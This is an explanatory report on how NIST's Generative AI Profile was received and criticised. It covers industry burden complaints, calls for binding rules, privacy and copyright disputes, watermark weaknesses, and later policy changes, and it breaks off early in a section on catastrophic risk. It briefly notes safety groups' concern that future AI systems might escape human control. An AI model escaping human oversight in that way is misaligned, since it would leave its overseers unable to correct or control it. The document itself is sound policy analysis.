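# Reception and criticism of NIST AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile

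## What the Profile is and who responded to it

NIST AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile, is voluntary US government guidance on managing the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video and other content. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft in April 2024 and the final text that July. Most of the detailed responses address the draft, so a criticism may concern wording that NIST changed or dropped in the final version.

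NIST is part of the Commerce Department and was founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It works on measurement science and technical standards. *NIST*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE, points out that the agency does not regulate industry. It has no power to make a company follow the Profile.

### The framework underneath

The Profile is a companion to an older and more general document, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023, which NIST wrote for any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

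- **Govern** covers policies, lines of responsibility and the amount of risk the organisation will tolerate. It runs through the other three.
- **Map** establishes context: what the system is for, who will use it, whom it could affect, and which parts come from outside suppliers. By the end an organisation should know enough for a first decision on whether to go ahead at all.
- **Measure** means testing for the risks found under map, before deployment and regularly afterwards, and writing down any that cannot be measured.
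- **Manage** is the response, which Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, gloss as controls and monitoring.

One of the harms described in the final Profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), is a false medical summary that leads doctors to a wrong diagnosis. Under the govern function, a hospital that wants a language model to summarise patient records would decide who answers for the tool and how much error is acceptable. Under map, it would work out where the summaries enter clinical decisions and whose model produces them. Under measure, it would check how often the summaries contain falsehoods, and under manage, it would respond by fixing, restricting or withdrawing the tool.

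Each function has categories and numbered subcategories. The outcome in Govern 1.1, for instance, is that an organisation understands, manages and documents its legal obligations concerning AI. NIST cautions that the actions under these headings are not a checklist and are not necessarily in order.

A "profile" adapts this scheme to a particular setting. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) gives hiring and fair housing as examples, and also allows for cross-sectoral profiles, which cover a technology or business process common to many sectors. The Generative AI Profile is cross-sectoral, so the same text has to serve a bank, a hospital and the developer of the model they both use. The framework prescribes no template for profiles, so NIST could choose the form.

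### From working group to final text

Work on the Profile began before any presidential order required it. On 22 June 2023 NIST announced a Generative AI Public Working Group of volunteers with technical expertise, whose first task was to gather input for a generative AI profile. On 30 October President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days to produce a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. The order set the same deadline for several other pieces of guidance, including one on secure software development and one on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws.

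The working group grew to more than 2,500 members, according to the Department of Commerce, but it dealt with only four topics: governance, content provenance (records or marks that show where a piece of content came from), testing before deployment, and the disclosure of incidents. NIST acknowledges in the final text that the Profile's suggested actions mainly address these topics. A later revision may add actions for other parts of the AI RMF. The Profile may therefore omit a subject because it was outside the group's scope, even if NIST thought it important.

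NIST released the draft Profile on 29 April 2024 with three other drafts, on secure software development, synthetic content and international AI standards. The official request for comments, which set a deadline of 2 June for all four, did not appear in the Federal Register until 7 May (NIST, 2024). Readers had just under five weeks to respond if they noticed the release on the first day, but less than four if they relied on the Federal Register. The four drafts together ran to more than 200 pages.

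The final Profile came out on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order. NIST had 54 days after comments closed to read the submissions and revise the text, and in that time it cut the number of suggested actions from more than 400 to just over 200. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* reports that the agency's AI Safety Institute published the first draft of a separate document on the same day, NIST AI 800-1, on preventing the misuse of powerful models.

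AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the order behind the Profile as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. A January 2025 order, reproduced by CounselStack, directed officials to identify actions taken under the old order that conflicted with the new administration's policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them as appropriate. The Profile still appears on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, which also announces an April 2026 concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure. NIST is now revising the framework itself.

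### The risk list and the suggested actions

The final Profile has two main parts. The first describes twelve risks that, in NIST's view, generative AI either creates or makes worse:

1. *CBRN information or capabilities*: easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. *Confabulation*: false content delivered with confidence, the fault that most people call hallucination.
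3. *Dangerous, violent or hateful content*: incitement, threats, and encouragement of self-harm or crime.
4. *Data privacy*: leaks of personal information, and correct inferences about people who never disclosed it.
5. *Environmental impacts*: the energy use and emissions of training and running models.
6. *Harmful bias or homogenisation*: discrimination, poorer performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike.
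7. *Human-AI configuration*: users who trust a system too much or too little, or become emotionally entangled with it.
8. *Information integrity*: false or misleading material at scale, whether by accident or by design.
9. *Information security*: help for hackers, and new ways to attack the AI system itself.
10. *Intellectual property*: unauthorised copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets.
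11. *Obscene, degrading or abusive content*: above all, synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults made without their consent.
12. *Value chain and component integration*: data, models and software from third parties that nobody has vetted properly or can trace.

The draft Profile also had twelve categories, three of them under somewhat different names, though accounts from the time disagree on the number. The Department of Commerce announced thirteen. Miller (2024), in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*, reported ten, but the article's ten bullet points name twelve, because two of the bullets each combine two categories. The law firm Hunton's summary, *NIST Generative AI Profile Highlights Actions for Addressing Data Protection Risks*, correctly gives twelve.

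The second and much longer part consists of tables of suggested actions, arranged by AI RMF subcategory. One of the shortest actions looks like this, with its row turned on its side:

| Field | Entry in the final Profile | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Action ID | GV-3.2-005 | The fifth action under Govern 3.2, which concerns roles and responsibilities in overseeing AI |
| Suggested action | "Engage in threat modeling to anticipate potential risks from GAI systems." | Work out in advance who might attack or misuse a generative AI (GAI) system, and how |
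| GAI risks | CBRN Information or Capabilities; Information Security | The entries on the risk list to which the action is relevant |
| AI actors | AI Design | The kind of work concerned, given once for the whole subcategory |

Other actions are more specific. For example, GV-1.3-003 calls for a plan to periodically test a highly capable model for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking abilities. The plan should be made before the model's development begins.

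### Who commented

NIST's public list of comments on the draft Profile has 82 entries from 81 submitters, since one person wrote twice. The entries divide roughly as follows by kind of submitter.

| Kind of submitter | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 26 | Amazon, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Lockheed Martin |
| Individuals | 13 | Eleven named people and one anonymous commenter |
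| Trade associations | 11 | BSA (software), CTIA (wireless), American Bankers Association |
| AI safety groups | 9 | Apollo Research, FAR AI, METR, Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Civil society groups | 7 | Data & Society, Electronic Privacy Information Center, Queer in AI |
| Universities and colleges | 6 | Stanford, MIT, UC Berkeley, Johns Hopkins |
| State attorneys general | 1 | Tennessee, jointly with 13 other states |
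| Others | 9 | Society of Actuaries, UL Research Institutes, Invest India |

The boundaries between these categories are debatable. Conjecture, for example, is a company, but it fits better with the AI safety groups because of its concern with the dangers of advanced AI. Still, the respondents are varied for a technical document from a standards agency, and AI safety groups outnumber universities even though AI safety was a small field in 2024.

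The list is not a representative sample of opinion, because the submitters chose themselves. They had to know about the draft, have time to read it and see some benefit in replying. People who were content with it had little reason to write. An entry may represent one person, an association's whole membership or 14 state law offices, so counting entries for and against a proposal would be a poor measure of its support. Google and Anthropic are not on the list, although companies can also express their views through trade associations.

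Of the 82 comments, 62 arrived on the day of the deadline. Four came later, including one from the trade association USTelecom on 26 June. NIST had warned that it might not consider late submissions.

### What the praise was for

Helen Toner gave an early favourable verdict, which Miller reported four days after the drafts appeared. Toner then directed strategy and research grants at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. She called the agency's achievement "really quite heroic", given its thin funding and staffing, its crumbling buildings and a White House deadline that the article puts at six months. (The order allowed nine for the final Profile.) She thought the drafts were "laying more bricks in the wall" and were useful for understanding the technology better and building a shared vocabulary for discussing it. She did not think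 they tried to be comprehensive or to solve problems.

This praise is for the package of four documents. In more detail, Toner praised the report on synthetic content as a compendium of competing techniques with their strengths and weaknesses, and the standards plan for sorting topics by how ready they were for standardisation. The article contains no comparable judgement from Toner on the Profile.

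Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, addressed the Profile directly. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia (2024) strongly supported NIST's open, consensus-driven process for developing it and called the result a strong evaluation of existing risks. Most of the submission, however, consists of requests for change. Garcia argued that intellectual property differs from the other risks because the harm is almost purely economic and the law already attaches a price to it. On this view, companies have every reason to address it without prompting, and may neglect risks that harm other people as a result. Garcia also asked NIST to be franker about how tools that track the origin of content threaten privacy and free expression.

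Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets, commended NIST on "an extensive document" and then went through the draft risk by risk. Such praise is routine in letters to a government agency, so the company's support for particular actions is better evidence of approval. It backed public benchmarking, documentation of data sources and structured reporting of flaws in models. Hugging Face hosts benchmark leaderboards and dataset documentation, so it was already doing work in the first two areas. Its requests included a separate action on data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping no more personal data than a task needs, and more attention to the energy that models consume after training.

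All three responses predate the final Profile. Two years after its publication, Irigoyen and colleagues included it in their survey of AI risk management, among official but non-binding frameworks from several countries. They briefly describe it as extending the AI RMF to risks such as confabulation, privacy and intellectual property, and adding content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure. Those last three come from the agenda of the 2023 working group. The survey's summary does not address whether organisations that carry out the Profile's actions end up with safer systems.

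## How much the Profile asks of companies

In responses to the draft Profile, trade associations said it set out more work than many companies could do, while advocates of regulation objected that a company could ignore all of it. These complaints can both be true, because the guidance contains a long list of tasks but companies face no penalty for dismissing it.

### A minimum of more than 315 actions

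NIST advised organisations to prioritise the draft's 400-plus suggested actions according to their own situation. But in the next sentence it called some subcategories "foundational" and said organisations should treat these as "the minimum set of actions to be taken".

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) represents nearly 400 companies in software, academic publishing, education technology and financial information. It counted over 315 actions with this label (SIIA, 2024). By its count, most of the draft belonged to the minimum, so the label did little to help a company decide where to start. The number was high partly because NIST attached the label to whole subcategories of the AI RMF, which made every action under a foundational subcategory part of the minimum, however specialised it was.

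SIIA called the draft "a strong foundation for continued work" but argued that the right set of actions depends on the system and the company. For example, a custom-built model used only inside one organisation does not carry the same risks as a model open to the public. SIIA also asked NIST to consider whether some foundational actions would burden small and medium-sized firms out of proportion to their benefit. It gave no estimate of hours or costs, so the burden on small firms is only a plausible prediction.

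It was also unclear who should do what. NIST acknowledged in the draft that actions for developers may not suit deployers, the organisations that put a model to use. But the tables did not separate the two, because under each table NIST listed only the relevant kinds of work, such as "Governance and Oversight", which both developers and deployers do. SIIA pointed out that a system's designer could not feasibly monitor what happens downstream, and that a third-party deployer could not document the data behind the model.

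BSA (2024), which represents software companies, likewise asked NIST to match its recommendations to an organisation's role. It wanted NIST to adapt its advice on red-teaming to particular circumstances, and to change its advice on independent audits and on when a company should assess a system's impact. BSA also warned that keeping records for a long time, which helps a company account for its decisions, can threaten the privacy of people who appear in those records.

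### The data-sharing example

SIIA's most detailed example was MP-4.1-012, a foundational action under the subcategory on legal risks from a system's components. The action concerned reproducibility, which means that someone else can repeat an experiment and get the same result. It combined several tasks:

- Share data publicly or privately, with a licence and a citation.
- Follow standard practices in writing code, and record experiments and their results.
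- Keep track of the software environment and everything it depends on.
- Record each version of a model, with its parameters and results.
- Document how the organisation manages data, and set up a process for testing and validation.

SIIA objected to the data sharing, saying it would create a security risk and expose valuable intellectual property to anyone with access. The objection is strongest against public release. The action also allowed private sharing under a licence, which gives a company more control but does not remove the risk. Most of the other tasks are ordinary practice in software engineering, and SIIA did not dispute them.

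The foundational label made MP-4.1-012 harder to defend. A research laboratory that publishes its findings has good reason to share data so that others can check them, but the label also made this action part of the minimum for a hospital that buys a finished model and has no training data to share.

In an appendix, SIIA listed 52 actions, including this one, and two whole subcategories that it wanted NIST to refine. Its reasons included technical feasibility, unsettled copyright and privacy law, and the lack of agreed standards for audits. The two subcategories, Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4, deal with retiring AI systems or switching them off. They remain in the final Profile, with six actions in total.

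### What NIST changed

The final Profile has 212 suggested actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. The tables listing them take up 34 pages. The trade associations' main requests compare with the final text as follows.

| Request on the draft Profile | Position in the final Profile |
|---|---|
| Reconsider the foundational label (SIIA) | The label is gone, and no other ranking replaces it |
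| Refine MP-4.1-012 (SIIA) | The action is gone, and Map 4.1 ends at MP-4.1-010 |
| Relate the risks to the AI RMF's characteristics of trustworthy AI (SIIA) | NIST names the relevant characteristics but keeps its risk list |
| Match actions to an organisation's role (SIIA, BSA) | Each organisation still has to do this itself |
| Revise the advice on audits (SIIA, BSA) | Measure 2.7, on security, no longer mentions audits |
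| Provide guidance for smaller firms (SIIA) | The tables have no separate set of actions for them |

NIST now describes every suggested action as a step that an organisation "can take". This answers the complaint that the minimum was excessive, but SIIA had also asked for help in setting priorities. The tables show which risks each action addresses, so a company can filter the actions by risk. For example, it would find four actions for environmental impacts, but no indication of which to do first.

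NIST kept some of what MP-4.1-012 covered. Other actions still concern documenting a model's training data, architecture and training process, but no action in the final tables suggests sharing data so that others can reproduce results.

The request about trustworthy AI concerned how the whole document was organised. The AI RMF gives seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, including safety, privacy and reliability. SIIA thought that the list of twelve risks looked like a competing scheme, even though every risk except environmental harm fit under at least one characteristic. It preferred to build on the seven characteristics, which would need fewer updates as research and law developed. NIST had already compared the AI RMF with Japan's AI guidelines for business, and SIIA hoped that a common vocabulary would make it easier to work with other governments.

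NIST's solution is only partly useful. For risks from third-party components, it lists all seven characteristics, which doesn't help a company decide where to focus. NIST also directs readers to Section 3 and Appendix B for these links between risks and characteristics, but the links are in Section 2, and Appendix B is the list of references.

SIIA had more success arguing that risk depends on a system's features. It listed architecture, training mechanisms, training libraries, applications and the degree of public access to a model. The final Profile has a very similar list, and NIST says organisations may adapt how they measure risk to these features. SIIA also wanted NIST to sort generative AI into categories and fit the actions to each, but NIST did not do this.

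Some companies wanted NIST to add more detail. OpenPolicy (2024), a technology company that helps other firms take part in policymaking, reviewed the draft's 25 actions under Measure 2.7. It proposed longer wording for ten of them and asked for no deletions. It also called for more automated monitoring and threat detection. OpenPolicy works with AI security start-ups, which could gain customers from such advice.

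NIST cut the 25 actions to nine, but the final version includes some of OpenPolicy's wording. One draft action suggested ways to measure whether security works, such as counting attempts at unauthorised access. OpenPolicy proposed adding "inference, bypass, extraction", three terms for attacks on AI systems, and the final version has the same words in the same place. NIST probably took them from OpenPolicy or from another comment with the same text. One of the actions NIST dropped, which SIIA had included in its appendix, was to count how many users had completed security training on content provenance.

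SIIA had argued that methods for auditing AI were still immature, and that an audit could expose trade secrets or sensitive data. In the draft, an action under Measure 2.7 advised companies to audit their supply chains and AI systems for security problems, but NIST removed this advice from the final version. In another action, NIST changed "security audits" to "security checks". The final Profile still suggests independent evaluations or assessments in proportion to the risk, in GV-3.2-001.

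The complaint about developers and deployers still applies. MS-2.9-002 suggests documenting a model's architecture, optimisation objectives and training algorithms, which are matters for its developer. Yet the kinds of work listed for that subcategory include deployment and end use but not development. A hospital could ask its supplier for the information, but it could not produce the documentation on its own. NIST says organisations should decide for themselves which actions apply to them. A large company can give this job to a compliance team, but a small one may have nobody to do it.

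The work also shrank less than the number of actions did. A single action on fairness, MS-2.11-002, includes field tests with different groups of people, red-teaming, statistical measures of fairness and manual review of a sample of outputs. NIST also expects organisations to apply the AI RMF and its playbook in addition to the Profile. For firms with little money, the Profile does point to one free resource, Dioptra, a software package that tests how well AI systems withstand attacks.

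### The case for binding rules

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, took the opposite view from the trade associations a week after the draft appeared. It argued that better guidance would not be enough, because many companies would "recklessly choose to ignore" the Profile however complete it became. It also objected that NIST had left out the risk of AI escaping human control. The group wanted Congress to make developers meet minimum safety standards, and its model bill included mandatory licences, hardware monitoring and whistleblower protection.

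The draft was too new for the group to have evidence of how companies would treat it, so the group's argument rests on companies' incentives. The same difficulty appears in the final Profile, where action GV-2.1-005 suggests that organisations protect whistleblowers who report illegal conduct or a well-supported risk to public safety. A company hiding such problems has the least reason to adopt this suggestion, even though its employees may need the protection most.

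In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) criticise the AI RMF because companies are free to ignore it and NIST does not specify how much risk is acceptable. They propose that a regulator set a limit on the risk of each kind of serious harm, and that developers be required to show that their work stays within it. As an illustration, they suggest a limit of 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons that cause a major security threat. They compare this with nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

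Their point about acceptable risk applies to the Profile too. NIST suggests that organisations set minimum thresholds before deployment (GV-1.3-002) and plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007). But each organisation chooses its own thresholds and decides which risks are unacceptable. Two developers could find the same danger in their models and make opposite decisions about release while both following the Profile.

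A numerical limit is useful only if someone can measure the risk. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident from failure rates and a well-understood design. But NIST describes the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature, and Wasil and colleagues accept that their proposal would need new research. They offer their figures only as examples.

Their proposal covers only advanced, high-risk systems, whereas the AI RMF applies to AI of every kind. Lawmakers could therefore impose strict rules on the few developers of the most capable models and leave a publisher or hospital with voluntary guidance. This would meet much of the demand for binding law without adding to the burden on most of the smaller firms SIIA was worried about.

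### Contracts, courts and Colorado

Guidance can also affect companies that never chose to follow it. The law firm Baker McKenzie argued in 2024 that organisations contracting for AI tools would be expected to base their risk management on established frameworks such as NIST's, and that lawmakers and courts would consider whether a company had followed such a framework when judging its approach to risk.

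Contracts are the clearest way for the Profile's suggested actions to become legal duties. These actions include adding contract clauses that let a buyer evaluate a supplier's processes (GV-6.1-006) and asking suppliers to report serious incidents (GV-6.2-007). If a hospital puts these terms in a contract, the supplier has a legal duty to the hospital even if it has never read the Profile. A national hospital chain may have enough bargaining power to insist on such terms, but a small clinic will probably have to accept whatever a large developer offers.

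Two years later, Dhiman reported in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treated the AI RMF as an expected baseline. That supports Baker McKenzie's forecast, although Dhiman is summarising other sources and gives no figures. The claim is also about the parent framework, and an agency can ask suppliers to follow the AI RMF without mentioning the Profile.

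Colorado was the clearest example of a state giving the AI RMF legal weight. Under the original version of its AI Act, SB 24-205, a company accused of breaking the act could use its compliance with the framework, or with the international AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for an affirmative defence. Such a defence lets a defendant avoid liability by proving certain facts, even if the accusation is otherwise sound. The act became law before the final Profile came out.

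Colorado repealed and replaced that act in 2026, as Dhiman notes. The episode supports Baker McKenzie's argument, since a legislature did give voluntary guidance legal value. It also supports the Center for AI Policy's argument, since the defence was valuable only because the act created liability, and the state could withdraw the defence without any change to NIST's text.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law setting minimum safety standards for advanced AI. The publication Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

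### The Profile since January 2025

The Profile had always been voluntary, so President Trump's rescission of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 did not change companies' legal obligations under it.

The rescission removed the presidential backing for the Profile, and later policy may affect its content. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF, the Profile's parent framework, according to NIST. If NIST also revised the Profile along these lines, the risk list's entries on information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias would be the most likely to change.

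There is little evidence of actual use, and most of it concerns the AI RMF. Dhiman calls the framework widely adopted. Schlenoff's slides on NIST's AI programmes, for an American National Standards Institute summit, mention plans for more guidance to help federal agencies use it. They also quote IBM, which told the White House in 2025 that the AI RMF could help align American AI policy with that of allies. IBM's statement shows that a large company values the framework for diplomacy, but not whether IBM applies it to its own systems.

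Adoption is hard to measure partly because NIST's framework has no certification. A company that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 must satisfy an accredited outside body, which typically returns for an audit every year. A company can say it follows the Profile without any such check, whether it has carried out most of the 212 actions or only a few.

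## Disputes over present harms

Privacy and civil liberties groups broadly supported NIST's decision to focus on harms that generative AI already causes, but they disagreed with NIST about how to categorize those harms and which ones deserved more attention. They also disagreed with each other about copyright.

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) clearly supported NIST's choice of focus. EPIC, a research and advocacy centre in Washington, argued that many developers play down the harm their systems do today, especially to marginalised communities, the environment and democracy, and emphasise "nebulous, potential existential threats" instead. It thought specific guidance would also show judges, legislators and enforcement agencies where leading companies were failing.

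### A companion or a rival framework

EPIC objected mainly to the structure of the draft Profile. The AI RMF already sorted risks and responses by the target of the harm, by the characteristics of a trustworthy system, and by the four functions. The Profile's risk list added another scheme, and NIST had not explained how it fitted with the others. EPIC warned that the result was closer to a "parallel risk management framework" than a companion to the AI RMF, and that it might weaken AI RMF safeguards that should also apply to generative AI.

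SIIA, a software trade association, had made a similar complaint. But EPIC, a privacy group, proposed sorting the risks by whom they harm and how, and suggested two existing typologies. One, by the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, covers physical, economic, reputational and psychological harm, among others. The other, by the researcher Joy Buolamwini, covers lost opportunities, economic loss and social stigma.

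Extortion illustrates why the categories of harm matter. EPIC pointed out that a fake message from a relative can be a tool of abuse even if nothing in it is obscene. EPIC's scheme classifies this as an economic or psychological harm to a particular person, but it has no obvious place on NIST's list. In the final Profile, the only suggested action that names extortion, MS-2.6-006, is tagged for CBRN and information security, so a company looking up the actions for abusive content would miss it.

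In February 2024, almost three months before the draft appeared, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, had made a broader argument to NIST that managing generative AI should be part of general AI governance and did not need a separate framework (CDT, 2024). The executive order required a separate document, so NIST could hardly drop it, but it could still decide how closely to tie the document to the AI RMF.

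CDT argued that public excitement about chatbots might lead companies to spend money on the risks of language models before they had basic documentation or staff for any kind of AI. It cited a KPMG survey in which only 19% of organisations thought they had enough in-house expertise for robust AI risk management. CDT accepted that general-purpose models pose a special difficulty. A tool built to scan CVs has a high risk of discrimination and a low risk of encouraging self-harm, but both risks may be unknown for a model with no fixed use.

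The final Profile advises applying the AI RMF as well, which answers much of what EPIC and CDT wanted. NIST did not sort the list of risks by victim, but a footnote offers three optional groups: technical failures, misuse by people, and effects on society. NIST took these partly from an international scientific report published in May 2024, so it must have written the footnote after the draft. The groups are based mostly on the cause of a risk, and data privacy appears in all three.

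CDT also wanted NIST to insist on valid measurements, meaning tests that capture what they are supposed to measure. A single fairness score, for example, may reflect only one of several things people mean by fairness. The final Profile addresses this in action MS-2.13-001, which suggests that organisations demonstrate the validity of each metric they use before deployment.

### EPIC's changes to the risk list

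EPIC wanted to merge confabulation with information integrity, arguing that a falsehood does the same damage whether a model produced it by accident or a propagandist used the model to create it deliberately. NIST kept the two separate. This is useful in practice because a developer can reduce accidental falsehoods by improving the model, but stopping propagandists also requires monitoring how people use it. EPIC acknowledged this difference but thought one heading could cover both.

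Few of EPIC's proposed additions appear in the final entries:

- **Elections.** EPIC cited fake audio of a Slovak party leader discussing how to rig a vote, which circulated shortly before a national election. The entry on violent and hateful content does not mention elections.
- **Local environmental damage.** The environmental entry covers energy use and emissions, but not the burden on people who live near large data centres.
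- **Work.** NIST mentions labour markets in its introduction to the risks, but not under human-AI configuration, where EPIC wanted a discussion of automation and the devaluation of labour.
- **Data minimisation.** EPIC wanted actions that explicitly endorse it, but no suggested action calls for it by name.

EPIC also proposed adding "data degradation" as a risk. It was concerned that the growing volume of low-quality synthetic content online makes reliable information harder to find and can degrade new models trained on that content. NIST covers the damage to models, known as model collapse, under bias and homogenisation, and suggests checking how much of a model's training data is synthetic. The risk list has no separate entry for the difficulty people face in finding reliable information.

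### Copyright and training data

Public Knowledge's point that companies need no prompting to deal with intellectual property, and may neglect other harms as a result, belongs to a longer argument. Garcia reasoned as follows:

1. US law sets damages for copyright and trademark violations, so a company can estimate what it might owe. Nobody can put a comparable figure on biased outputs.
2. Rightsholders have a financial reason to enforce their rights, and sometimes to claim more than the law gives them. Garcia pointed to abusive takedown notices and to "trolls" who bring weak cases in the hope of a settlement.
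3. To be safe, companies train models on a narrower range of material. The models then represent fewer groups and viewpoints, which makes their outputs more biased and more alike.
4. They may also block outputs that merely resemble an existing style. Copyright law does not require this, and it limits what users can express.

The legal part of this argument is strong, but the effect on training data is a prediction, and EPIC's account of the industry is evidence against it. EPIC described developers as collecting ever more data with little regard for its quality or relevance. If that account is accurate, the threat of lawsuits had not made them very cautious. The effect on bias would also depend on which data a company left out and whether it could license similar data.

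EPIC wanted NIST to say more about intellectual property. It listed harms beyond infringement: human-made work loses value, creators may suffer psychologically, and online platforms may sell content to AI companies without giving its creators any say. Garcia accepted that creators may want control over their work for reasons of dignity, but thought US intellectual property law was poorly suited to protecting that interest.

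BSA (2024) asked NIST to "enable full legal use of data" for training, including copyrighted and personal data. This is close to Garcia's position on copyright, but it conflicts with EPIC's request that developers collect less personal data and use it only for specified purposes. BSA's request also leaves open the main question of which uses are legal. In 2024, US courts had not settled when training on copyrighted works counts as fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence.

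Garcia proposed new wording for four suggested actions. The table paraphrases the relevant part of each.

| Draft Profile | Garcia's proposal | Final Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Use trusted training data that is licensed or open source (MP-4.1-017) | Use trusted sources and get an independent legal review | Check whether using proprietary or sensitive data is lawful (MP-4.1-010) |
| Count the data items that intellectual property rights cover (MS-1.1-018) | Drop this, or only assess the data sources | The count is gone; MS-2.6-002 suggests assessing infringement in training data |
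| Compile statistics on infringement (MS-2.8-001) | Call it "alleged" infringement | The action now begins with "actual policy violations" and does not say "alleged" |
| Review training data for intellectual property and scan outputs for plagiarised material (MG-3.1-007) | Change "plagiarized" to "copyright infringing" | Review the data and remove intellectual property "where appropriate"; "plagiarized" stays (MG-3.1-004) |

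The revised advice on licensed data suits both Garcia and BSA, because the test is now whether a use is lawful rather than licensed. The first action under Govern 1.1 changed similarly. Holistic AI's *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles* quotes the draft version, which listed kinds of protected material, such as patented and copyrighted work. The final version refers instead to copyright and intellectual property law. NIST also dropped a passage about journalism that Garcia thought could imply publishers had a right to payment.

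MG-3.1-004 changed in the opposite direction, adding advice to remove material that was not in the draft action. Most modern writing is under copyright, so a company that took this advice literally would have little text left for training. The words "reasonable" and "where appropriate" let each company decide how far to go. NIST did not add Garcia's warning about excessive caution, and its entry on intellectual property does not cover the wider harms to creators that EPIC raised.

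### Watermarks and records of origin

More than 30 actions in the final Profile mention content provenance. Critics of the drafts thought NIST expected too much of the available techniques or gave too little attention to their side effects.

Garcia was concerned that records of origin can reveal sensitive information about the people who make and share content. NIST's appendix lists the creator, time and location among the details that metadata can include. A person who posts an AI-edited video criticising a government could reveal their identity through its metadata. Developers can make these records more robust by hiding them from users or making them hard to remove, but Garcia warned that both measures increase the risk to privacy. Incomplete or inaccurate records could also lead to mistaken copyright claims.

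EPIC worried that watermarks are too easy to remove. Its comments addressed NIST's separate draft on synthetic content, but they also matter for the Profile, which suggests the same techniques. EPIC cited University of Maryland research that found ways to strip watermarks from images and to insert false ones, which could make a genuine photograph look synthetic. EPIC still considered watermarks a useful but imperfect aid to transparency, and asked NIST to list the limitations of each technique.

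SIIA supported work on provenance but thought the technology and its standards needed more time before NIST endorsed any one imperfect approach. It expected small and medium-sized firms to find the provenance actions especially burdensome.

These critics are hard to satisfy all at once. A more durable watermark would meet EPIC's objection but could worsen the problem Garcia raised. In its comments on the synthetic content draft, BSA supported research and policies to limit people's ability to remove watermarks and metadata, which is the kind of durability that concerned Garcia. The conflict is less severe if a watermark shows only that a machine produced the content and contains no information about the user.

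The final Profile suggests that organisations document how provenance data affects privacy and consider removing personal information (MS-2.2-002), and that they measure how often authentication methods give false results (MS-2.7-005). But it also suggests documenting each instance in which content is "generated, modified, or shared", to provide a "tamper-proof history" (MS-2.8-003). The Maryland research casts doubt on whether a history that depends on watermarks can be tamper-proof, and a log of every share could create the privacy risk that Garcia described.

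Garcia had asked NIST to repeat in the Profile its statement from the synthetic content draft that none of these techniques is a comprehensive solution. In the final appendix, NIST advises organisations to document the limitations of provenance data but omits that statement. Neither the appendix nor the suggested actions mention free expression.

### The instruction to remove social topics

A year after the final Profile came out, the White House objected that NIST's guidance covered too many social concerns. In its AI Action Plan, it told NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. These subjects overlap heavily with the harms to democracy, the environment and marginalised communities that EPIC had accused developers of neglecting.

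The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) presents the change as a protection for free speech. It also says the government should buy advanced language models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". The Profile gives some support to the concern about speech. MG-3.2-005 suggests filters against "false" content as well as illegal and violent content, and a company that followed this government advice might block lawful speech. But false content can also do damage. NIST cites a synthetic image of a Pentagon explosion that briefly lowered the stock market.

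The instruction names the AI RMF, not the Profile. If NIST applied it to the Profile too, the extent of the changes would depend on how broadly NIST read the instruction. More than half of the 212 suggested actions are tagged for information integrity, harmful bias or environmental impacts, but only three of them use the word "misinformation", and none mentions climate change. NIST could therefore delete the terms and leave most of the advice intact, or reconsider whole entries on the risk list.

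A revised AI RMF would affect the Profile in any case, because NIST uses the framework's subcategories as headings in the Profile's tables of actions. The heading for Map 1.2, for instance, calls for teams that "reflect demographic diversity". If NIST removed those words from the AI RMF, the Profile would quote an outdated version.

In April 2026, NIST still listed the July 2024 Profile in its publications catalogue. NIST was still revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) in August 2026, according to a notice on the framework's online edition.

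## The treatment of catastrophic risk

The final Profile covers only risks for which evidence already existed when NIST wrote it. NIST left out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems", but said that later updates might add some. EPIC had welcomed the draft's focus on present harms. AI safety groups worried instead that future systems might escape human control or help someone kill very large numbers of people.

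### The case for the evidence rule

NIST is a measurement agency, and nobody can measure how a system that does not yet exist will behave. The Profile treats risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the severity of its consequences, and both are guesses for future systems. Many of the Profile's readers could not act on such guesses. A hospital that buys access to a language model can check the summaries it produces, but it cannot influence how the developer trains the next model. Listing more risks would probably also have meant suggesting more actions, and trade associations were already complaining that there were too many.

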